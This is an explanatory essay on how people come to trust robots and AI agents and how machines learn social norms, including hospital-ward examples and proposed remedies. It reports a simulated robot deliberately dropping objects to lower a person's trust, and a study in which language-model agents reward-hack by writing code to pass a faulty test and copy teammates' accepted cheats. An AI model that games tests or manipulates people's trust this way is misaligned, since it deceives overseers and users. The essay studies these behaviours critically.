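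In *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues, 2015), 56 adults could go along with the answers of iCub, a humanoid robot. They did so more often on functional questions than on social ones. The few who followed it on social questions followed it less on functional ones, so their trust in its social judgement hadn't grown out of trust in its competence.

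*Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors* reports that people found robots least trustworthy when they behaved incorrectly, and that politeness did not offset this. However, the study measured trust with only two questions, so it could not distinguish between the two kinds of trust.

### A sociable robot that makes mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2026) reports an experiment on broken norms and trust. Fifty men talked and made decisions with Pepper, a humanoid robot. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded. For the other half, it spoke the same words but kept still. A hidden operator controlled the robot in both conditions by following a script, according to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*.

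Each participant had three interactions with the robot, Pepper. The first was four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or music. In the second, the participant chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for one of the other two. In the third, the participant ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could revise the ranking. Pepper made no errors in the first two interactions. During the painting task, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks, asked people to repeat themselves and defended its choices with illogical reasons.

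Self-reported trust dropped sharply for both versions of the robot, and its influence on people's decisions fell by more than half. The researchers also measured activity in the front of the brain and levels of the hormone oxytocin, which popular accounts link to affection. When the expressive robot made errors, activity rose in regions that people use to reason about other minds, and people with more oxytocin trusted it less. The researchers think the hormone signals wariness in this situation. They conclude that an expressive robot engages people more but can also lose more of their trust.

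The evidence that errors damage trust is stronger than the evidence that charm makes the damage worse. The chain from brain activity through oxytocin and trust to decisions comes from exploratory analyses. The errors also came last in the main sequence, though additional analyses with a varied order gave small effects in the same direction. An earlier experiment by Lucas and colleagues also suggests that charm makes the damage worse. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* reports that people who had a friendly conversation with a robot before it made errors trusted it less than people who had not.

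Topoglu and colleagues call the errors violations of cooperative norms, but the robot was both rude and incompetent. Interrupting someone breaks a norm of conversation, whereas an illogical argument is also a good reason to ignore the robot's advice. Some of the lost influence may therefore reflect well-calibrated trust. The experiment cannot separate the effect of rudeness from that of incompetence, and Pepper had not learned any of the norms it broke. Hidden operators are common in this field, and Heron and Lau (2026) point out in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration* that researchers have rarely studied how trust forms with fully autonomous robots.

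### Does trust have to run both ways?

Trust between people is partly reciprocal, and Zonca and Sciutti argue that this may also hold with robots. They summarise an experiment in which a person and an iCub robot made perceptual judgements and signalled how much they trusted each other's. The robot's judgements were extremely accurate, but people did not learn from it when it showed a lot of trust in them, because that trust made it seem incompetent. They still hid their distrust if they expected to work with the robot again.

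How people behave towards a robot may not reflect what they believe about it, which is a problem for any robot that estimates trust from behaviour. For example, a nurse who lets a robot carry on may trust it, or may just be polite.

Zonca and Sciutti suggest that a care robot could respond to a patient's distrust by trusting the patient less, to signal that the patient has broken a social norm. They reason that the patient might then trust the robot more and benefit from its help. This seems a poor idea if the distrust is justified. A patient who refuses a pill because the robot brought the wrong one yesterday has done nothing wrong, and a robot that punishes her discourages the behaviour that keeps her safe. Zonca and Sciutti are also wary of the opposite case, in which a robot returns a patient's trust by allowing more independence than is safe.

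People's sense of obligation towards a machine may depend on whether it can learn. *Are you willing to steal from a robot?* (University of Turku, October 2026) describes studies in which participants imagined that a supermarket cashier had undercharged them. The cashier was either a human or a robot, and either quick or slow to improve after customers reported errors. Participants were more inclined to be dishonest with a robot that learned slowly than with one that learned quickly. For human cashiers, the speed of learning made no difference.

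One possible explanation is that reporting a mistake seems pointless if the robot will just repeat it. That would give machines that learn norms an advantage, since people would have more reason to correct them. But participants only imagined the situation, and they might act differently with real money.

### When should a machine trust a person?

A robot also depends on its human partner. Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020), in *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the example of taking apart an electric car battery. The person positions the battery and the robot loosens the screws. If the battery is the wrong way round, the robot may drive its screwdriver into one of the modules. A robot that never trusts the person has to check everything, which slows the work down, while one that always trusts the person will eventually have an accident. Alhaji and colleagues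 propose that the robot should watch for signs such as whether the person is paying attention and following safety rules, and reduce its speed or force when its trust is low.

A person's high trust in the robot can also be a warning sign. Someone who relies on the robot too much may take risks, and the robot should then trust that person less.

For Centeio Jorge (2026), in *Modelling Artificial Trust for Effective Human-AI Teamwork*, a doctoral dissertation, a machine's trust is its belief about how trustworthy a person is for a particular task in particular surroundings. One version combines ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the partner) and integrity (keeping to acceptable principles):

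*T* = *w*₁ × ability + *w*₂ × benevolence + *w*₃ × integrity.

The weights given to ability, benevolence and integrity depend on the task. Suppose a car that can drive itself or let its owner drive rates the owner at 0.9 for ability, 0.7 for benevolence and 0.5 for integrity. For changing lanes, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a trust score of 0.84. For admitting to being tired, weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 0.58. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones are difficult to get because the car can observe only the owner's behaviour.

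Centeio Jorge tried to infer these qualities from how people helped two agents collect items in a simulated supermarket. People's choices seemed to depend more on each task's benefits and drawbacks than on their relationship with the agents. Later parts of the dissertation therefore used competence and willingness, and suggested asking people about both directly. In a simulated rescue task, participants wanted a robot to consider what they were willing to do, but only when the work wasn't critical.

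There is no objective measure of a person's trustworthiness to check such estimates against. Acting on an estimate can also prevent its correction. Suppose a car uses the Beta model and its owner makes mistakes on the first two drives. The estimate falls to 1/4, and it stays there if the car then always takes over. Ten good drives would have raised it to 11/14, or 0.79, but the owner never gets to make them. A designer could avoid this by letting people show what they can do when little is at stake.

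Some researchers object to the word "trust" and prefer "expectation" or "reliability". Changing the word would not remove the main worry, which is how the score is used. Alhaji and colleagues stress that they want to prevent accidents, not judge workers, but an employer could use the same data to judge them. Centeio Jorge notes that people have good reason to fear that being classed as untrustworthy could lose them a job or a loan.

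### Does more trust make a better team?

Trust should be "calibrated rather than simply maximized", according to the Pepper researchers in George Mason University's *When robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*. Chen and colleagues had shown in 2018 why this matters. In their task, a robot arm clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for something, its human partner can let it continue or step in and move the object. The team scores as follows:

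| | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, letting it take the glass is worth 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 9 on average, so the person should allow it only if *p* is above 0.75. The threshold for the can is two thirds, and a bottle is always worth leaving to the robot.

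The robot treats trust as a hidden quantity from 1 to 7, which it estimates from its own performance and from when the person steps in. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which a single decision-maker cannot see the whole state. Its estimates of how trust rises and falls come from data on 222 people online. The robot learned to start with the bottles and leave the glass until trust was high. A comparison robot that ignored trust started with the glass, the most valuable object.

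The robot never failed in the tests with people. Among 201 people who watched it on video, those with the trust-aware robot stepped in 31 per cent less often for the glass and 54 per cent less often for the can. Among 20 people who worked with a real robot arm, the reduction was 71 per cent for the glass, and nobody stepped in for the can. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored higher in both experiments, although average trust did not differ significantly. They seem to have done better because the robot earned trust before it needed it.

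Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that dropped the glass nine times out of ten and could also fail on purpose. Letting this robot take the glass would be worth −7.8 on average, so a good partner would step in. When the robot planned for the team's score, it first reached for the can to see what the person would do. If the person didn't step in, it deliberately dropped the bottles so that the person would trust it less and rescue the glass. When it planned to maximise trust, it began with the glass, because an early failure would damage trust least. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the average score was −1.36 when the robot planned for the team's score and −1.65 when it planned to maximise trust.

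These were simulations, and nobody knows how people would react if they discovered that a robot had dropped things on purpose. The strategy that worked with real people could also lead them to trust a clumsy robot too much. In the model, every success raises the same overall trust score, so handling three plastic bottles successfully makes people more willing to trust the robot with a wine glass. That was fine for a robot that could handle the glass, but a clumsy one could gain their trust the same way.

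### When an agent shapes what people expect

*Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in May, takes this approach further. It proposes agents that estimate and influence people's expectations, comfort and satisfaction as well as their trust. The agent is rewarded for both progress on the task and the person's satisfaction. For example, it might slow down to rebuild somebody's trust, or explain its movements so that people understand what it can do.

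Tsoi and colleagues also suggest that an agent could sometimes exceed low expectations to create a pleasant surprise. Suppose a robot completes eight out of ten tasks, and satisfaction is the number it completes minus the number the person expected. Satisfaction is then −1 for a person who expected nine and 3 for one who expected five. By this measure, the robot would do best by persuading people to expect little, and they might then waste effort on tasks it could have done for them.

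The proposal acknowledges that an agent able to influence people for their benefit can also influence them to their detriment, a problem it calls "influential inseparability". Tsoi and colleagues reply that agents influence people anyway, and that designers can limit this influence only if they model it. They suggest capping how fast an agent may change someone's trust and adding terms that protect people's autonomy, but they have not built either safeguard. A speed cap would be crude because it would delay a robot that needs to warn people about a broken gripper but allow one that slowly flattered its way into their confidence.

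Their own evidence is preliminary and concerns the harmless kind of influence. Students were told to steer Spot, a four-legged robot, either competently or incompetently. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated competence, and their ratings correlated with the instructions at 0.69. People can evidently tell good steering from bad, but this doesn't show that an agent can make them trust it more or less than its performance deserves.

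An agent's influence becomes manipulation when it arranges evidence to get the reaction it wants instead of giving people accurate evidence. A useful test is whether the method would still work if people knew about it. Starting with the bottles passes if the robot can also handle the glass. Dropping bottles on purpose fails because it works only while people believe the drops are accidents, even though it gives them a more accurate view of the risk to the glass. Chen and colleagues considered this method because their robot arm could not speak. A robot that can speak could tell people that it often drops glasses.

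The agent's goal also matters. Centeio Jorge proposes that the agent should minimise the gap between its estimate of its own trustworthiness and its estimate of how trustworthy the person finds it. Unlike a reward for satisfaction, this gives the agent no reason to make people expect too much or too little. But the agent has to know its own limits. If Sally's robot had unknowingly learned the wrong norm, it would confidently teach the nurse to rely on it.

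## What if the norms a machine learns are wrong, unfair or disputed?

A robot can misread the people around it, as the orchard learner did when it inferred rules that nobody followed. It can also learn accurately how people behave and still act badly, because people often don't behave as they should.

*Real-world ethics in palliative care*, a systematic review of ethical problems that specialist staff report, describes two studies in which clinicians' view of a patient as "good" or "bad" could affect how fairly they treated patients. In a Dutch study, nurses had trouble feeling sympathy for a patient who regularly flew into a rage and used abusive language. Staff considered such judgements a problem. But a robot that learned from how quickly nurses answer each patient's call could learn to keep difficult patients waiting, and the response times would not show that the nurses regretted the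 delays.

Sanctions give a robot better evidence of what people think others should do. But a group can approve of a practice that treats some people unjustly, and the people it harms may have no say. Even a robot that knew everything a group does and approves of would not know whether the group's norms are justified.

### The loudest ward

Suppose a delivery robot serves two hospital wards, East and West. They often call it at the same moment, and one of them then has to wait. East's staff complain about 60 per cent of their waits, and West's staff about 10 per cent. But West's requests are urgent 30 per cent of the time and East's only 10 per cent, independently of each other. These numbers are illustrative. Over 100 such clashes, three possible rules would on average give:

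| Rule | Complaints | Urgent requests delayed |
|---|---|---|
| East always first | 10 | 30 |
| Take turns | 35 | 20 |
| Urgent requests first, otherwise take turns | 40 | 3 |

A robot that learns to avoid complaints will always serve East first. The hospital's complaint figures will look excellent while patients on West wait for urgent supplies. The best rule for patients brings four times as many complaints, so more training of the same kind won't teach the robot to follow it.

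A robot that learned by watching human porters could learn the same rule if the porters already give in to East's complaints. More observations would only make it more confident in that rule. The robot could also change how people behave. If West's staff notice that complaining works, they will probably complain more too, and the robot will still have learned nothing about which requests are urgent.

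Asking the staff in private might help. Most of them may think urgent requests should come first but wrongly assume their colleagues are happy with things as they are, like the Oregon landlords in Bicchieri's example. But private questions won't reveal a problem if the staff sincerely defend a practice that harms patients and nobody asks the patients.

### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

Shortcuts can become normal in a group even when a written rule forbids them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording its design and predictions in advance. The agents ran on six language models, five from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

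Each agent received a programming problem with visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some cheated by writing code that gave the wrong answer just where the faulty test expected it. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent earns a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

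Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat that the check had accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Cheating started in these teams without a planted example, as 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the agents working alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty team record and instructions without the sentence.

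Vaid then varied how the record presented the same cheat. When a label marked it as accepted, 96 per cent of agents copied it. When agents also read that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68 per cent still copied it. In another experiment, agents running on GPT-4.1 saw a header describing the record as an account of what teammates had done, for information only. Cheating fell only from 86 to 80 per cent, even though these agents also had a written rule about what they ought to do.

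Agents may copy an accepted cheat because it looks like permission or because it shows them a method that works. Both reasons seem to matter. Agents copied identical code at different rates depending on its label, which suggests that they treated acceptance as permission. But many also copied rejected cheats, which suggests that the example itself helped them.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. But when the networks worked on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the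 rule.

The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Training may therefore be able to stop cheating from spreading this way, although Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether a machine would copy a person's shortcut as readily, or whether people would copy a machine's, though both are plausible. Vaid cites research in which people broke rules more often after seeing signs that others had. In a hospital, software might mark a safety check as complete when a busy nurse had skipped it, and robots that learned from the log could then treat skipping as acceptable. But all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and about four fifths of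 the agents used the same model. A nurse who sees a robot skip a check might also object rather than copy it.

### Whose norms should a machine follow?

Vaid's agents broke a clear rule, but in many other cases people disagree about the rule itself. Nearly every culture has moral prohibitions, but Nichols gives examples of how much they vary. The Mbuti, a people of central Africa, think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. Parts of Korea forbid all marriage between first cousins, while Saudi Arabia permits it. In parts of south India, people may marry the child of their father's sister or mother's brother, but not of their father's brother or mother's sister. A robot that pooled observations from all these places could learn a rule that none of their people accept.

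The same thing can happen within one building. Suppose a care home asks its 30 residents whether a robot should tell relatives about a fall when the resident would rather keep it private. Eighteen say it must, and twelve say it must not. On Malle and colleagues' scale from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (required), the average is 0.6. The robot would treat telling relatives as roughly optional, a view none of the residents holds. A majority vote would produce a clear rule but override the twelve.

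The home could let each resident decide, since a fall mostly concerns the person who fell. That doesn't work for norms about shared spaces, such as whether the robot may play music in the lounge. A robot also needs norms for visitors. If a family doesn't drink alcohol, should its robot only avoid serving it, or also stop a guest from opening a bottle?

When learned norms are wrong, unfair or disputed, somebody has to decide whose norms apply. LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether an AI system is aligned without specifying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates the choice of principles from the question of who has the right to choose them, and on what basis.

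MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* summarises a 2025 article in which Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three current training methods: collecting moral judgements from a crowd, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it to follow a written set of principles. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives enough reason to believe that a controversial answer is right, or makes it politically legitimate.

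### When values and norms come apart

A group may also stop believing in its own norms. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) propose a way to think about this in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*. The paper, which appeared in a track for speculative ideas at the AAMAS conference in May 2026, sets out a research programme but does not test it.

They consider groups in which people and organisations act through software agents and remain accountable for them. Values such as care or security motivate members from within, while norms motivate them from outside, through what members expect of each other. A group is in equilibrium when its norms fit its members' values, so that members can act on both. In disequilibrium, a member sometimes has to choose between following a norm and acting on a value.

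Ajmeri and colleagues give examples from a pandemic. Someone gets vaccinated although their religious principles oppose it. A lung patient has to work with people who don't wear masks. Most passengers ignore a strict mask rule. A vaccination requirement stays in force after the pandemic has ended. A machine that measured only compliance would detect that the passengers were breaking the rule but might miss the other three problems.

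High compliance can also mislead, since people may follow a norm out of agreement or fear of punishment. The simulated groups that settled on blue berries planted them diligently, although no agent preferred blue. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore want to also measure how often people contest a norm, how fair they find its enforcement and how much of a burden it is.

A group can return to equilibrium if the organisation revises its norms or members reconsider their values. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest that each process has a tipping point. For example, many people might abandon a norm at once when they lose confidence that the organisation protects something they care about. A norm that people adopt quickly may also change what they value. Nobody yet knows how to locate either tipping point in a real group.

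If norms change too slowly, they become irrelevant or people stop trusting them, but if they change too quickly, people can no longer coordinate. A hospital robot that updated its norms every night might be right about how the ward worked the day before and still confuse everyone there by changing its behavior so often.

Equilibrium is useful for detecting trouble, but it doesn't make a norm fair. If the staff of both wards came to think that the loudest ward deserves to go first, their values would fit the norm perfectly, and West's patients would still wait. How a group reaches equilibrium also matters, because a machine could reduce the mismatch by persuading people to value whatever the norm already requires. Judged only by fit, that would be a success. Ajmeri and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They want the measures to account for minority values, and note that some rebellion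 and disobedience may be desirable.

### Different standards for robots

Even a norm that is fair for people may be wrong for a robot. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* summarises experiments in which people accepted a human nurse forcing a patient to take medication, but not a robot doing so in identical circumstances. They accepted either one disobeying an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. If a nurse sometimes makes Sally take her pill, a robot that learned from watching the nurse would copy her in a situation where people want it to behave differently.

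Whether people judge a machine differently from a human depends on the decision. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with a total of 5,837 participants. People approved less of withdrawing life support when an AI doctor made the decision than when a human doctor did, and it made no difference whether the AI decided or only gave a recommendation. But they judged the two doctors alike if the doctor kept life support on, or ended a patient's life at the patient's own request. Part of the gap came from a belief that the AI was less competent and less able to explain itself. The gap could therefore shrink as AI improves, and a robot that had learned today's standards for robots might need to update them.

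Research on moral dilemmas is more divided. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* reports studies by Malle and Scheutz in which people blamed a robot more for letting four people die than for sacrificing one person to save them, but blamed a human more for making the sacrifice. However, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* cites a study by Komatsu and colleagues in which people judged humans and robots similarly.

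A newer experiment suggests that people may care less about whether the agent is a robot than about who designed it. In August 2025, Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 adults in the United States about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. Diverting it would save the four but kill another miner. Each participant judged one of four agents:

| Who people judged | Diverting is permissible | Should divert |
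|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming it to divert | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Approval did not differ significantly between the repairman and the first robot. When the description mentioned engineers, approval was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than for the first robot, though one of these four differences narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence that approval also differed from the repairman's is weaker.

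Chen and Xie conclude that designers could target three different sets of norms: those people apply to humans, to machines, or to those who program machines. Training a robot to copy human behaviour targets the first. Chen and Xie suggest that people may object to programming the choice because it turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. That worry also applies when a developer copies a norm from one robot to a thousand. Others may object to leaving such a decision to a machine at all. The experiment didn't specify whether the engineers wrote a rule or trained the robot on data, so its results don't show how people would judge a norm that the robot had learned.

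These studies mostly used short written stories, and life-or-death dilemmas are a poor guide to everyday tasks such as deliveries and pill reminders. Still, the studies give designers a reason to learn from how people react to robots as well as from how people behave. Examples of such reactions are much scarcer than examples of human behavior, because people have encountered few robots.

### What the remedies would cost

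One remedy is a safety limit that learning cannot change. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent that represents a prohibition, such as the one against running a red light, from a technical barrier that prevents the action. Vaid's agents had the prohibition in their instructions, but nothing prevented them from breaking it. Barriers suit a few serious, clearly defined harms, such as giving a patient more than a maximum dose. They do little for West, because the hospital can't block unfair waits until the robot can recognise an urgent request. They also rule out justified exceptions, such as a car entering a junction on red to let an ambulance pass. When the right limit changes, the robot will keep enforcing the old one until somebody updates it.

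Another option is to train the robot under controlled conditions before it meets patients. In the Nautilus interview, Dey says that keeping people involved in training could prevent many, but not all, problems with bias. She also favours restricting access to some models to prevent misuse by bad actors. Controlled training works only if it resembles the job. Vaid's agents seemed mostly honest when tested alone, but many cheated once the instructions explained how the system accepted code, and nearly all did after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. A hospital robot should therefore face staged complaints and colleagues who take shortcuts before it starts work. But trainers cannot stage everything, and they bring their own assumptions about how a ward should run. If the robot's norms stay fixed after training, it cannot adapt to a ward that does things differently for a good reason.

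People can also supervise what the robot learns later. Suppose a hospital has 40 robots, each proposes five changes to its norms per week, and a supervisor needs ten minutes to assess each change. Assessing them all would take about 33 hours a week, nearly a full-time job, and the robots could not adapt until the supervisor had assessed their changes. A supervisor from East might also see nothing wrong with serving East first.

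Vaid's results suggest that supervisors need to act early and control what other machines see. After an honest agent's warning, 20 per cent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82 per cent copied one that the record already marked as accepted. Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. Vaid proposes testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread. In a hospital, this would mean holding back each new norm until someone had checked it, so a useful discovery on one ward would take longer to reach the others.

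Such checks are easier when norms are readable, like LLawCo's laws, because anyone who reads "serve East before West" can see that something is wrong. Chen and Xie say that written rules are easier to interpret but scale poorly and cope badly with new situations, while learned behaviour is more flexible but can reproduce the biases in its data. A robot limited to norms that people can write down would lose some of the tact that makes learning attractive, such as sensing when a patient wants to be left alone. The written norm may also differ from what drives the robot's behaviour. Vaid cites evidence that the reasons language models write down can leave out the causes of what they do, so supervisors would have to compare the robot's stated rules with its deliveries.

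Finally, people need a way to contest a norm. Ajmeri and colleagues suggest letting members test a norm's limits by deviating from it in low-risk ways and giving their reasons. The organisation could then propose revisions and choose among them through a fair, transparent process that is hard to manipulate. An ordinary complaints desk wouldn't meet that standard, because East would use it most. The hospital would do better to compare the two wards' urgent delays every week, whether or not anyone complained, and to appoint someone to speak for patients who can't.

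Hearings take time, and a bad norm may stay in force until they end. But Ajmeri and colleagues warn that an organisation that keeps adjusting its norms to its members' preferences may follow passing demands. The hospital could reserve hearings for changes that make somebody worse off. The robot could then learn a quicker route or a friendlier greeting without asking anyone, but it would need approval before changing which ward waits.
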